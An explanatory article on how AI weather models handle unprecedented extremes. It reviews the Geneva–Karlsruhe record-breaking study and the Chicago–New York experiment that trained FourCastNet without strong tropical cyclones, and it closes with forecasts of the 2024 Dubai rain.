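# AI weather models and unprecedented extremes: the Geneva–Karlsruhe record study and the Chicago–New York gray swan cyclone research

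## AI weather models, physics-based models and weather without precedent

AI weather models are neural networks that forecast the weather from patterns in past weather data. Conventional forecasting systems use physics-based models, which start from the current state of the atmosphere and calculate how it will change by solving the equations that govern the motion of air. Meteorologists also call this numerical weather prediction. On most standard measures, the best AI models now match or beat conventional systems for forecasts up to about ten days ahead, with a tiny fraction of the computation.

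In April 2026 two groups of researchers drew public attention to the difficulty AI models have in forecasting unprecedented weather. One group, centred on Karlsruhe and Geneva, had found that physics-based models forecast record heat, cold and wind more accurately than AI models. The other, centred on Chicago and New York, had trained an AI model on data without strong tropical cyclones and found that it could not forecast the strongest ones. Weather beyond all recent experience tends to do the most harm because societies prepare for the extremes they remember, so a forecasting method that fails in such weather is a poor basis for warnings. Later in 2026 a dispute arose over whether AI models in general have this weakness or only the models of a few years ago.

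### How each kind of model makes a forecast

A physics-based forecast starts from measurements by weather stations, satellites and aircraft. These leave large gaps, so data assimilation combines them with a recent short forecast to estimate temperature, wind, pressure and humidity at every point of a three-dimensional grid. A computer then solves the equations for momentum, mass, energy and water to calculate conditions a few minutes later, and repeats the calculation from each result until it reaches the forecast day. Modellers represent clouds and other processes too small for the grid with approximate formulas tuned to past weather, but the physical equations themselves do not limit temperatures to the highest yet recorded. According to the University of Geneva's *AI falls short in predicting weather extremes*, this method requires a supercomputer to solve millions of equations several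 times a day.

The usual benchmark is HRES, the single high-resolution forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Its grid spacing is 0.1 degrees, about 11 kilometres at the equator.

An AI weather model replaces the equations with one very large adjustable function. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, write it for FourCastNet, a model from the chip maker NVIDIA, as

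x(t + Δt) = M(x(t), θ)

Here x(t) is the state of the atmosphere at time t, described by 20 variables on a global grid, Δt is six hours, and θ is the network's adjustable numbers. During training, the network takes a past state and predicts the state six hours later, and the training program adjusts θ slightly to reduce the difference between the prediction and the state that followed. For longer forecasts, the program feeds each output back in as the next input. A five-day forecast takes twenty steps, and any error in an early step carries into all the later ones. Other models take twelve-hour steps, and Pangu-Weather, from Huawei, combines a six-hour network with a 24-hour one. Training one FourCastNet took Sun and colleagues about seven days on four graphics processors. Once trained, models of this kind run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than the leading physics-based ones.

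The past states come from ERA5, the European Centre's reconstruction of past global weather. The Centre runs a physics-based model over past decades and corrects it with observations from the time, producing a complete map for every hour on a grid of 0.25 degrees (about 28 kilometres at the equator). So even a model with no physics in its design learns from data that a physics-based model helped to produce. Developers mostly train on data from 1979 onwards, which is a short sample of the climate. An event that strikes a given place once in a thousand years has roughly a 4 per cent chance of appearing there in 39 years of data.

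### Errors, averages and rare events

Lead time is how far ahead a forecast is made. Forecasters commonly summarize accuracy at each lead time with the root mean square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error.

RMSE = √( Σ w · (forecast − truth)² / Σ w )

The weights w account for the fact that grid cells cover less area towards the poles. Squaring makes large errors count more. Four equally weighted forecasts with errors of 1, 1, 1 and 5 degrees have an average error of 2 degrees but an RMSE of about 2.6.

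"Truth" in the formula is an estimate. By convention, researchers check AI models against ERA5, and HRES against its own starting states, a dataset called HRES-fc0 (the forecast at lead time zero). If they checked HRES against ERA5, differences between the two datasets, which have unequal resolution, would count as forecast errors even at lead time zero. The datasets also differ in how many extremes they contain. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, counted 53,345 wind records over land for 2020 in ERA5 and 338,235 in HRES-fc0, measured against the same past maxima. They suspect that HRES-fc0 has more because its grid is finer. ERA5's midnight and noon states (in universal time) also use observations made up to nine hours afterwards, compared with only three hours for HRES-fc0, which gives an AI model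 that starts from ERA5 a small advantage over HRES.

A model's average error over all weather reveals almost nothing about its error in the rarest weather. Zhang and colleagues found 162,751 heat records in 2020, but they looked at 244,450 land grid cells twice a day for a year, or about 179 million cases, so records make up roughly one case in 1,100. Suppose one model has an RMSE of 2.0 degrees on ordinary days and 3 on record days, while a rival has 1.9 on ordinary days and 6 on record days. Over all days, their RMSEs are about 2.00 and 1.91, so the rival scores better despite having twice the error on record days. Many earlier evaluations did look at extremes separately, but to collect enough cases they often used a threshold such as the most extreme 5 per cent of the test data, which mostly captures moderate events.

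All the models named so far are deterministic, meaning they issue one value for each place and time. A probabilistic model issues a set of possible outcomes. If 5 of 50 forecasts put tomorrow's temperature above 40 °C, the forecast probability is 10 per cent. The European Centre's physics-based version is the IFS ensemble, about 50 forecasts started from slightly different conditions. AI makes much larger sets practical, and *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes a system that runs up to 1,000. Larger sets are more likely to include rare events. Even a good set of 50 will miss an outcome with a true chance of one in a hundred about 60 per cent of the time.

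Deterministic and probabilistic AI models also differ in training. Developers usually train deterministic models to minimise squared error, which favours forecasting the average of the possible outcomes and so flattens sharp peaks. They train probabilistic models with scores that reward getting the whole spread of outcomes right. Zhang and colleagues expected probabilistic models to have similar trouble with records because they train on the same ERA5 data, but did not test any; their slides dated 7 May 2026 list that evaluation as ongoing. Others have since run such tests. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026), for example, found that two operational AI models improved on the IFS ensemble by a larger margin near tropical cyclones than over the globe as a whole.

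### Three meanings of "unprecedented"

In a hypothetical example, the August training data for a single grid cell consist of three days: 20 °C with a wind of 2 metres per second, 20 °C with a wind of 8, and 40 °C with a wind of 2. The three days form a triangle when plotted with temperature on one axis and wind speed on the other.

A new day at 43 °C with a wind of 2 is unprecedented in the everyday sense. It beats the local record.

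A day at 35 °C with a wind of 7 breaks no record, because the training data already include a hotter day and a windier one, but its combination of heat and wind is new. At 35 °C, the triangle formed by the three known days extends only to a wind of 3.5, so this day lies well outside it. The triangle is the convex hull of the training data, the smallest shape without dents that contains every point. No weighted average of the three days can fall outside it.

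If the highest temperature anywhere in the training data is 50 °C, in a desert cell, then 43 °C is new for our cell but within the range the model was trained on. A day at 52 °C would be outside that range.

For each grid cell and calendar month, Zhang and colleagues take the highest value in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017 (the lowest, for cold) and count any later value beyond it as a record-breaking event. They do not update this threshold when a new record is set in the test year, because the AI model is not retrained on it. They decided against using the convex hull of the training data to identify extrapolation, partly because computing it is infeasible in high dimensions, and one FourCastNet state already contains about twenty million numbers. They also cite an argument by Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun that in high dimensions nearly every new data point falls outside the hull, so almost any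 forecast would count as extrapolation. The record test is stricter, since a point that breaks a record in even one variable is always outside the hull.

Records in the Geneva–Karlsruhe study are a looser standard than they sound because they are monthly. A January afternoon can break one at a temperature the same grid cell reaches every spring. Sun and colleagues point out that many AI models rescale each variable by its global average and spread rather than by local statistics, so whether an event is out-of-distribution (unlike anything in the training data) may depend on what happened elsewhere.

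*Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026), a later paper on the Dubai storm of April 2024, builds this into its definitions. An event is globally unprecedented only if it is stronger than every *dynamically similar* event in the training data, meaning every event driven by the same kind of weather system. Around Dubai, 60 millimetres of rain fell in twelve hours, compared with a previous maximum of 33 in the training data. The event was not globally unprecedented, however, because storms of the same type had brought as much or more rain to other parts of the Northern Hemisphere.

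### Gray swans

The Chicago–New York group calls its unprecedented events gray swans. *Grey swan tropical cyclones* (Lin and Emanuel, 2015) brought the term into climate science from earlier writing on risk. A gray swan is outside experience, but someone who combines physical knowledge with historical data could foresee it, at least roughly, and prepare. A black swan is also outside experience, but nobody sees the disaster coming, so people can only react quickly.

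By this standard, Lin and Emanuel exclude Hurricane Katrina, because earlier studies had anticipated its effect on New Orleans, and Typhoon Haiyan, because a typhoon in 1897 had raised the water in the same area to a similar height. To find gray swans, they generated thousands of artificial storms with a model that draws the large-scale conditions statistically and then computes each storm from physics. Among 7,800 storms simulated for Tampa, Florida, in the climate of 1980–2005, the worst raised the sea by 5.9 metres, which would be expected less than once in 10,000 years. They also found intense cyclones forming inside the Persian Gulf, where nobody has recorded one. They argued that such predictions are useful only with a probability attached.

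Sun and colleagues redefined a gray swan as a physically possible event rarer and stronger than those in the *training set*. An event can therefore be a gray swan for a model but familiar to people, and their experiment depends on this. The Category 5 storms they tested had all happened, and were gray swans only because the researchers had removed comparable storms from the training data. Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, still use the term in its older sense, for plausible events that nobody has observed, and create some by slightly altering the starting conditions of real hurricanes. One of their altered versions of Hurricane Fiona (2022) turns west into the United States much as Hurricane Sandy did in 2012, with a central pressure more than 20 hectopascals lower than Sandy's.

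### Who published what, and when

The cyclone work is the older of the two. *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* went online as a preprint on 19 October 2024, and the journal PNAS published the paper on 20 May 2025. The University of Chicago publicised it at the time in *AI is good at weather forecasting. Can it predict freak weather events?*. Four of the six authors, including Sun and Hassanzadeh, then wrote a short account for SIAM News, the magazine of the Society for Industrial and Applied Mathematics. The repost of that article is undated, but it cites the PNAS paper and refers to a 2025 conference as having taken place "earlier this year", which puts it between late May and December 2025.

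The society's press release followed on 16 April 2026, and outlets such as Smart Cities Dive carried it. The release presents the findings as a discovery and refers readers to the "recent" SIAM News article, but the Chicago–New York item of April 2026 summarized earlier experiments. The central experiment had been public for eighteen months and in print for eleven.

Science Advances published the record study on 29 April 2026, but it was not new to specialists. Zhang and colleagues had posted a preprint in August 2025 under a slightly different title, *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, and submitted the paper to the journal on 8 September 2025. *AI-boosted rare event sampling to characterize extreme weather* (2025) cites the preprint. The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology issued a press release, *Physics-based Weather Models More Reliable Than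 AI for Extreme Events* (2026), on 4 May.

The record study's first author, Zhongwei Zhang, is a statistician at Karlsruhe. Zhang began the work as a postdoctoral researcher in Geneva under Sebastian Engelke, the last author. Their co-authors Erich Fischer, of ETH Zurich, and Jakob Zscheischler, of the Helmholtz Centre for Environmental Research in Leipzig and TU Dresden, study climate extremes. On the cyclone paper, Y. Qiang Sun, Pedram Hassanzadeh and Dorian Abbot are geophysical scientists at Chicago, and Jonathan Weare is a mathematician at New York University. The other two authors are Mohsen Zand and Ashesh Chattopadhyay. Hassanzadeh declared a seat on an advisory council of NVIDIA, whose model failed the cyclone paper's test. Zhang and colleagues declared no competing interests.

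## The cyclone experiment: training a model without strong storms

The physics of a tropical cyclone is much the same at every strength. Water evaporates from a warm sea and condenses in rising air, which heats the air and lowers the pressure at the storm's centre. The lower pressure strengthens the winds, which then evaporate more water. An AI model that learned these relationships from weak cyclones might therefore be able to forecast a stronger cyclone than any in its training data. Neural networks usually do badly on cases unlike those they trained on, and *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* tested whether cyclones are an exception because weak and strong ones share the same physics.

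Two earlier results had made this seem plausible. Hakim and Masanam (2023), in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, started Pangu-Weather from the average weather of a season, which is smoother than any single day in its training data, and added one local disturbance. The disturbances spread outwards at realistic speeds, although the researchers had expected effects all over the globe at once because nothing in the training prevents this. In one test they placed an area of low pressure over the tropical Atlantic in average late-summer conditions. Lows shallower than about 5 hectopascals (hPa) did not develop, while deeper ones quickly grew into hurricanes and moved north-west along the usual track. When the researchers removed all moisture from the air, a low that had grown rapidly in moist air decayed. In another test they created an area of low pressure about five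 kilometres up with no wind around it, and within about six hours the model had produced winds roughly in balance with the pressure.

Rackow, Koldunov and colleagues (2024) tested three AI weather models in different climates in *Robustness of AI-based weather forecasts in a changing climate*. They made ten-day forecasts from every day of 1955, 2023 and a simulated 2049 about 1.5 °C warmer than 2023. Temperature errors in the simulated year were about as small as in 2023, but two of the models drifted towards the cooler climate of their training data. The European Centre's AIFS cooled by 0.04 °C a day and Pangu-Weather by 0.07 °C a day. Pangu-Weather also cools by 0.03 °C a day in present conditions.

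Neither result shows whether a model can forecast storms stronger than any it trained on. Pangu-Weather had trained on many hurricanes, so it could develop one from an unusual starting state without exceeding the strengths in its data. Rackow and colleagues averaged forecast errors over the whole globe and year, so their result mostly reflects ordinary weather. To test strength alone, Sun and colleagues needed a model that had trained on weak cyclones but no strong ones.

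### How the researchers removed the storms

The team chose FourCastNet, a model that Pathak, Subramanian and colleagues had introduced three years earlier in *FourCastNet* (2022). Hassanzadeh and Chattopadhyay worked on both that paper and the cyclone study. FourCastNet was the first leading AI weather model that other researchers could train for themselves, and it takes much less computing to train than Pangu-Weather or Google DeepMind's GraphCast. This mattered because the team could not adapt a finished model, whose training had already included strong storms. They had to train every version from random numbers, and training all 25 would have taken a single graphics processor about 700 days.

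Each training sample is a map of global weather at one moment, with one map every six hours. The Full set contains every map from 1979 to 2015. To make the noTC set (short for "no tropical cyclones", though weak ones remain), the researchers removed every map in which the lowest sea-level pressure between 30°S and 30°N was below 988 hPa. Sea-level pressure averages about 1,013 hPa, and stronger cyclones generally have lower pressure at their centres. The researchers also removed the two preceding maps, covering the previous 12 hours, because the last stage of FourCastNet's training compares forecasts two steps ahead with what actually happened. Otherwise, the model would still have been trained to predict the strong storms. These cuts removed a quarter of the data, or roughly 13,500 of 54,000 maps.

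A model might do worse on strong storms because it trained on less data, or because the missing maps come mostly from the cyclone season. The Rand set controls for both. It has the same size as noTC and the same distribution over the year, but the researchers randomly dropped maps without strong storms, so Rand keeps every strong storm. The maps missing from noTC make up a third of Rand, compared with a quarter of Full. If the Rand models succeed where the noTC models fail, the amount of data cannot be the reason.

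The team trained five models on each set because networks trained on identical data but with different random starting values make somewhat different errors. Two more sets, each without strong storms in just one ocean, brought the total to 25 models. Apart from the data, Sun and colleagues changed the original training procedure only by adding random noise to the inputs, which they found essential to keep all the forecasts stable.

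### What "Category 5" means here

The test storms come from 2018 to 2023, after the training data ends. Forecasters normally classify hurricanes by sustained wind. On the Saffir–Simpson scale, Category 3 begins at 96 knots (178 km/h) and Category 5 at 137 knots (252 km/h). Sun and colleagues used pressure in ERA5 instead. They counted a storm as Category 5 if its central pressure stayed below 970 hPa for at least 12 hours, and 20 storms qualified.

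A real Category 5 storm usually has a much lower pressure than that. ERA5 values are averages over grid cells, which smooth out a cyclone's small, violent core. Hurricane Lee, one of the 20, had an estimated central pressure of 926 hPa at its peak, based on instruments dropped from aircraft, but only about 960 hPa in ERA5. The 988 hPa cutoff makes sense because real Category 3 storms have a median pressure of 987 hPa in ERA5. Cyclones also reach their peak later in ERA5 than in the official records, and the delay grows with the strength of the real storm, according to *Assessing the representation of tropical cyclones in ERA5 with the CNRM tracker* (2024).

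Real Category 5 storms are also more numerous, with five to seven in an average year, so six years should bring 30 to 42. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) report in *Supporting Information* that one of the 20 test storms never existed; an error in the physics-based model behind ERA5 generated a strong cyclone in the Southern Hemisphere in March 2018. Of the other 19 storms, 13 were in the Western Pacific and four in the North Atlantic.

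These discrepancies barely affect the comparison between Full, Rand and noTC, because ERA5 supplied both the training data and the values used to check the forecasts. They do limit what success would show about forecasting real storms. *Global Forecasting of Tropical Cyclone Intensity Using Neural Weather Models* (2025) points out that a model trained to reproduce ERA5 cannot directly produce intensities that agree with the official storm records. For example, a forecast of 960 hPa for Lee would have counted as perfect in this experiment, even though it was 34 hPa higher than the storm's actual pressure.

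### Hurricane Lee

Lee formed in the tropical Atlantic on 5 September 2023. *Hurricane Lee* (Blake and Nepaul, 2024), the US National Hurricane Center's official report, describes its strengthening as explosive. Between the mornings of 7 and 8 September, its winds rose from 75 to 145 knots and its central pressure fell from 986 to 926 hPa. Stronger winds aloft then disrupted the storm, which weakened rapidly the same day.

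For Lee, as for every test storm, the researchers prepared 51 starting states: the ERA5 map and 50 copies of it with small changes. They took these changes from the European Centre's estimates of its own uncertainty and reduced them to a tenth of their size. Running five models per training set from each state gave 255 forecasts per set.

The Full and Rand models forecast Lee's rapid strengthening fairly well, though about a day late. Almost all of their forecasts fell below 970 hPa. All the noTC forecasts had Lee weakening from the start and then recovering very slowly, and none went below 980 hPa in five days. Sun and colleagues call a 980 hPa storm a moderate Category 3 in the PNAS paper but a Category 2 in their SIAM News article, and Sun also spoke of a Category 2 forecast to the University of Chicago's news office. Category 3 fits the paper's conversion better, since a typical Category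 3 storm has 987 hPa in ERA5.

Whichever category is right, the noTC forecasts are false negatives. Anyone relying on them would have prepared for a much weaker storm. All 255 forecasts agreed, so they gave no sign that they were wrong.

The forecasts' agreement is poor evidence that the outcome is certain, because their starting states differed only slightly and small differences tend to stay small in AI models. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) ran Pangu-Weather with different step lengths and found that very small differences grew slowly with six-hour steps, which FourCastNet also uses. In a physics-based model, the smallest differences grew by orders of magnitude within a day or two.

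### Results for all twenty storms

The team started forecasts at two points in each storm's life. The weak-phase start was one day before the storm's pressure in ERA5 reached 988 hPa, when the storm still resembled those in the noTC training data. The strong-phase start was one day after, when the starting map already showed a cyclone stronger than any in that data.

From both starts, the Full and Rand models followed the storms' deepening fairly well but consistently tended to make them too weak. Earlier evaluations had found the same tendency in other AI models. Rand did about as well as Full, so losing a quarter of the training data made little difference as long as the strong storms stayed in.

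When started from a storm's weak phase, the noTC models had some success on the first day. As the real pressure approached 988 hPa, their storms almost stopped strengthening, and the typical forecast barely got below 980 hPa. When started from the strong phase, the models weakened storms that were really still intensifying. Sun and colleagues describe this as the model relaxing towards the range of pressures in its training data. It resembles the drift that Rackow and colleagues found in the warmer climate, but is much faster and has more serious consequences.

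A few noTC forecasts did reach 970 hPa. The researchers found that the calculations in these forecasts had become unstable and were about to blow up, so the low pressures did not represent a realistic storm. None of the noTC forecasts reached the storm's lowest pressure in ERA5.

The 5,100 forecasts for each training set and starting phase provide less evidence than their number suggests, because they all cover the same 20 storms, one of them fictitious. But the difference between noTC and the other two sets is large and appears with both starting phases, and the Rand models rule out the most obvious alternative explanation.

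The way the researchers removed strong storms from the training data may have contributed to the failure. Suppose ten storms in the original data have a pressure of 990 hPa, and six of them fall below 988 hPa within the next six hours. The rule for noTC also removes the 990 hPa maps of those six, because they come just before a strong storm, and leaves only the four storms that stayed above 988 hPa. A model trained on these examples would learn that storms near 990 hPa stop strengthening, which is false. This misleading sample of moderately strong storms could help explain why strengthening slowed so sharply near the cutoff in the noTC models.

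A model facing a real gray swan would have trained on the complete record up to the strongest known storm, including the cases that went on to intensify, so the effect would be weaker than in the experiment. The effect is hard to avoid in this kind of experiment, because keeping the maps from just before a strong storm would mean using that storm as a training target.

### What the missing storms did not affect

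On standard tests, the noTC models scored about as well as the other two versions, both over the globe and over the tropics alone. The researchers made forecasts from the 1st and 15th of each month of 2018 and evaluated them for winds about 1.5 kilometres up and for the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface, a common summary of the large-scale weather pattern. They used the RMSE and the anomaly correlation coefficient, which measures how well the forecast departures from normal weather match the real ones (1 is a perfect match).

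The models were also equally good at forecasting weak cyclones. The team tested them on storms that reached Category 1 or 2 in the official records and had a lowest ERA5 pressure between 988 and 1,000 hPa. This is the range that noTC retains, so the result shows that removing the strong storms did not make the models worse at forecasting ordinary ones.

More surprisingly, the noTC models predicted the paths of the 20 strong storms about as accurately as the Full models did. Large-scale winds steer a cyclone, and those winds are not rare. A forecast could therefore put a storm in the right place and still be badly wrong about its intensity. AI models with complete training data also forecast paths well but intensity poorly. *Evaluation of Tropical Cyclone Track and Intensity Forecasts* (2024) tested two versions of FourCastNet, along with GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, on Northern Hemisphere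 cyclones from May to November 2023. Their position errors were comparable to those of the best operational models, but their intensity errors were larger than those of the simplest method, which uses only the storm's current behaviour and the averages of past storms.

The usual scores would not have revealed a problem with the noTC models. Sun and colleagues conclude that developers who claim their model can extrapolate to unseen extremes should have to prove it with tests designed for the purpose.

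### Why strong midlatitude storms did not help

The researchers applied the 988 hPa limit only in the tropics, so the noTC training data still include winter storms over the North Atlantic and other midlatitude seas, where pressure regularly falls below that limit. The noTC models were therefore trained on pressures as low as 965 hPa outside the tropics, yet they could not forecast that pressure in a tropical cyclone.

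Sun and colleagues explain this by the different physics of the two kinds of storm. A tropical cyclone gets its energy from condensing water vapour, and its strongest winds blow close to the centre. A midlatitude storm gets its energy from the contrast between warm and cold air masses, and its winds are arranged differently. To show the difference in the data, the researchers compared how often each combination of sea-level pressure and 10-metre wind speed occurs in each region. In the tropics, winds become markedly stronger as pressure falls below 1,000 hPa. Between 40°N and 60°N the connection is much looser, and light winds are common even where the pressure is very low.

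FourCastNet takes in winds, temperatures and humidity along with pressure, so a deep midlatitude low gives it an example of low pressure with different accompanying conditions from those in a tropical cyclone. In their SIAM News article, Sun and colleagues write that the noTC model "could learn" from these storms. They argue the opposite in the rest of that passage and in the PNAS paper, so the word "not" is evidently missing.

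The distributions show that the storms differ, but do not prove that this difference caused the failure. A network can also infer a rough location from the weather maps, since latitude and the shape of the land leave traces in them. The noTC models might therefore have learned that pressure in the tropics never falls below 988 hPa, whatever happens elsewhere. The models with storms removed from only one ocean could still forecast strong storms there to some extent, which is some evidence against a purely local limit. But they had trained on strong storms in other tropical oceans, so the noTC models could still have learned a limit for the tropics as a whole.

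### The gradient-wind test

Another possible explanation is that the noTC models failed because they produced physically impossible storms. Researchers often suggest that building physical laws into AI models would help them with unprecedented weather, and if broken physics had caused the failure, this would be an obvious remedy. Sun and colleagues checked a relationship called gradient-wind balance, which holds approximately in the air circling a tropical cyclone above the lowest layer of the atmosphere:

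g ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV

The left side is the inward force from the pressure difference, where Z is the height of a given pressure surface, r is the distance from the storm's centre, and g is the acceleration due to gravity. Pressure surfaces dip towards the centre of a cyclone, and ∂Z/∂r is their slope. On the right, V is the speed of the wind around the centre, V²/r is the centrifugal force on the circling air, and fV is the Coriolis force, which comes from the Earth's rotation and depends on latitude through f.

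At 20°N, where f is about 0.00005 per second, a wind of 50 metres per second at 50 kilometres from a storm's centre has a centrifugal term of 0.05 metres per second squared and a Coriolis term of 0.0025. Dividing their sum by g gives a pressure-surface slope of about 5.4 metres per kilometre. If a forecast has this wind but a much flatter pressure surface, its pressure gradient is too weak to hold the air on its circular path.

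The researchers calculated the wind that would balance the slope of the 500 hPa surface in each storm and compared it with the average wind around the centre. The two matched at every distance in ERA5, but in the forecasts they differed within about 200 kilometres of the centre, and the difference was largest in forecasts that started in a storm's strong phase. The balancing wind reached about the right speed but peaked too far from the centre.

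The Full models violated the balance about as badly as the noTC models. They seemed slightly better after weak-phase starts, but the difference was within the uncertainty. Since the Full models could forecast strong storms without satisfying the balance, the lack of balance cannot be the main reason the noTC models failed. Sun and colleagues infer that they failed mainly because their training data contained no comparably strong storms.

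This leaves open whether physical constraints would help. In the abstract of the October 2024 preprint, the team wrote that the result implied that enforcing such constraints may not improve forecasts of gray swans. They dropped that sentence from the published abstract, and in the paper they add that penalising imbalance during training could help a model learn the relationship, though it might reduce accuracy. In SIAM News they list physics-informed learning among the possible ways forward. The experiment did not test any model with a built-in constraint, so it is weak evidence either way.

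The balance is also an idealisation. *Assessing the ability of a stretched-grid deep-learning weather prediction model* (2026) notes that it strictly applies to a storm with steady strength and position, and that even physics-based forecasts need not satisfy it exactly. A storm that is intensifying fast should depart from it a little. But the ERA5 versions of the same storms stayed close to balance, so the idealisation cannot explain the much larger departures in FourCastNet.

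Other AI models may keep wind and pressure in balance better than FourCastNet. Pangu-Weather adjusted its winds to the pressure in Hakim and Masanam's test. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) reports that altering a cyclone-related feature inside another AI model during a forecast of Hurricane Ida changed wind and pressure together, and that the two stayed in balance when the alterations were moderate. Neither test used a storm stronger than those in the model's training data, so they show only that not every AI model has FourCastNet's imbalance.

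### How far the result reaches

FourCastNet was already an old model when the paper appeared. Its developers, Pathak and colleagues, had found it slightly less accurate than the European Centre's physics-based model after about three days. Sun and colleagues expect other AI models to have the same weakness because they learn in much the same way. They also note that newer models were no better than FourCastNet at forecasting cyclones in the 2023 evaluation. These are reasonable grounds for suspecting that the weakness is shared, but all the models in that evaluation were deterministic, and nobody had repeated the experiment on the newer ones.

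In the preprint, the team wrote that AI weather models "will fail" to forecast extremes without precedent anywhere in the world. In PNAS, they softened this to "might fail" and described the wider implications as speculative. According to the April 2026 press release, as carried by Smart Cities Dive, Hassanzadeh's team "explored a range of popular AI weather models", including GraphCast, GenCast and Microsoft's Aurora, but the cyclone experiment used only FourCastNet. Later evaluations such as *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* cover newer models, but with strong storms still in the training data, which is a different test.

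Tropical cyclones may also be an unusually hard case. Sun and colleagues allow that a model might learn some other extremes from milder examples. Heat waves and cold spells, for instance, depend on winds carrying warm or cold air between regions, which also happens in ordinary weather. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) offers some evidence that this can work for rainfall, using StormGen, an AI system that generates artificial rainstorms. StormGen's developers withheld the most severe storms from training, then gave the system the initial rainfall of each withheld storm and an instruction to produce an extreme one. The generated storms went beyond the limit of the training data, towards the longest and most intense of the withheld storms. This was an easier task than FourCastNet's, because FourCastNet had to predict an extreme storm from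 the weather map without such an instruction.

The size of the gap also matters. The noTC models had to get from 988 hPa to below 970, skipping most of the range from Category 3 to Category 5. They typically got about 8 hPa past their limit. A real record might exceed the previous one by less than that, and the experiment does not show how the models would perform with a cut at, say, 975 hPa.

Finally, the experiment shows that an AI model needs strong storms in its training data, but it includes no physics-based forecasts, so it does not show that a physics-based model would have forecast the same 20 storms better. Lee was hard to forecast even with physics-based models. According to Blake and Nepaul, the Hurricane Center's forecasters predicted from their first advisory that Lee would strengthen rapidly, but it did so sooner than they expected, and their early intensity forecasts were too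 low. The American physics-based models GFS and HWRF forecast Lee's intensity well, but most of the other guidance did not beat a simple baseline built from past storms and current trends.

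## Learning from other regions: ocean basins and the Dubai rain of 2024

The noTC models were trained without strong tropical cyclones from anywhere in the world. A working forecast model will often have more relevant examples to learn from, because many events that are new to one region have already happened in another. *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* tests whether a model can learn from such distant events, using two more sets of models, each trained without strong storms from just one ocean.

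### Strong storms missing from one ocean

The team applied the 988 hPa cutoff only in the tropical Western Pacific to make the noWP set, and only in the tropical North Atlantic to make noNA. The Western Pacific has far more strong cyclones, so its storms account for about 51 per cent of the maps missing from noTC, while North Atlantic storms account for only about 9 per cent. Since noTC lacks a quarter of the full data, noWP lacks roughly 13 per cent of all maps and noNA roughly 2 per cent. Losses of that size should not matter in themselves, since the Rand models were trained with more maps missing and still did well.

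The team tested the noWP models on the 13 Western Pacific storms and the noNA models on the four North Atlantic ones. Both did much better than the noTC models. They forecast strengthening for every storm, whether the forecast started in the storm's weak or strong phase, and predicted pressures well below 970 hPa for many of them. Both did worse than Full overall, though noWP performed about as well as Full on three of the 13 Pacific storms.

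Comparing the noWP and noTC models isolates the effect of training on distant storms. Both sets of models trained on weak Pacific cyclones but no strong ones. The noWP models also trained on strong cyclones from other oceans, which was enough for them to forecast strong Pacific cyclones with some skill. The group later called this kind of learning translocation, in contrast to extrapolation from weaker events.

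The researchers suggest that noWP and noNA fell short of Full because they had fewer intense storms to train on. That is plausible for noWP, which lost about half of them, but less so for noNA, which kept roughly nine-tenths. As in noTC, the cutoff also left a misleading sample of moderately strong storms in the affected ocean, which may have partly offset the benefit of training on intense storms from other oceans. The test included only four Atlantic storms, too few to say much more.

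The April 2026 press release, in Smart Cities Dive's *Can AI accurately predict weather?* (2026), gives the example of using cyclone patterns from the Atlantic to predict cyclones in the Pacific. The experiment did not test that pair of oceans alone, because most of the strong storms left in noWP were in the eastern Pacific, the Indian Ocean and the Southern Hemisphere rather than the North Atlantic.

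### Why location might have prevented this

In the same release, Hassanzadeh calls the result "an encouraging finding that was not expected". A network can infer location from the weather maps, so it could learn a separate rule for each region. The noWP models could have learned that pressure in the tropical Western Pacific never falls below 988 hPa, because their 37 years of training data contained no exception.

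Neural networks can be very poor at filling such gaps. In *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather*, Messori, Lau and colleagues (2026) describe a 2019 experiment by Scher and Messori on the Lorenz-63 system, three equations that describe a simple chaotic flow. A network trained on the system's full range of behaviour reproduced it almost perfectly, but networks did very badly on any part the researchers had left out of training.

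In their SIAM News article, Sun and colleagues conclude that FourCastNet learned structures that storms in different places share, and did not overfit on location by tying what it learned too closely to particular coordinates.

Learning from other regions seems to require storms with similar physics. Cyclones in the Western Pacific and the North Atlantic differ mainly in the large-scale winds around them. They get their energy in the same way, and the researchers found much the same combinations of pressure and wind in both oceans. Midlatitude storms, which have different physics, did not help the noTC models. However, the storms that helped and those that did not also differ in latitude. A model with one rule for the tropics and another for the midlatitudes would have produced the same results, so the experiment cannot show that physics alone made the difference.

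### Forecasts of the Dubai storm

The idea of translocation came from the Dubai rain of April 2024, which Michael Kremer, an economist at Chicago, suggested as a test case. Analyzing that storm inspired the cyclone experiment, although the cyclone paper came out first. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) asked whether AI models could have forecast the storm and, if so, how, in *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation*. Science Advances published the study in 2026 as *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*.

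The storm caused widespread flooding, five reported deaths and about three billion US dollars of insured losses. In ERA5, average rainfall over a box of 100 by 100 kilometres around Dubai reached 60 millimetres in 12 hours, nearly twice the previous maximum of 33. The individual conditions were less unusual. The southerly wind and the humidity about 1.5 kilometres up were both near the top of their local ranges, and the pressure was ordinary. But the training data for the region contained no case of such a strong wind carrying such moist air, so the northward flow of moisture was unprecedented there.

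The researchers tested three AI models that forecast rain: GraphCast, AIFS and FuXi, from Fudan University in Shanghai. Five days ahead, all three predicted the timing to within about 12 hours. GraphCast and AIFS forecast peaks of more than 50 millimetres, and their totals for 15–17 April were about 10 and 15 per cent too low, respectively. Eight days ahead, GraphCast still forecast more than 40 millimetres, which exceeded anything in its training data for Dubai. AIFS did about as well at seven to eight days.

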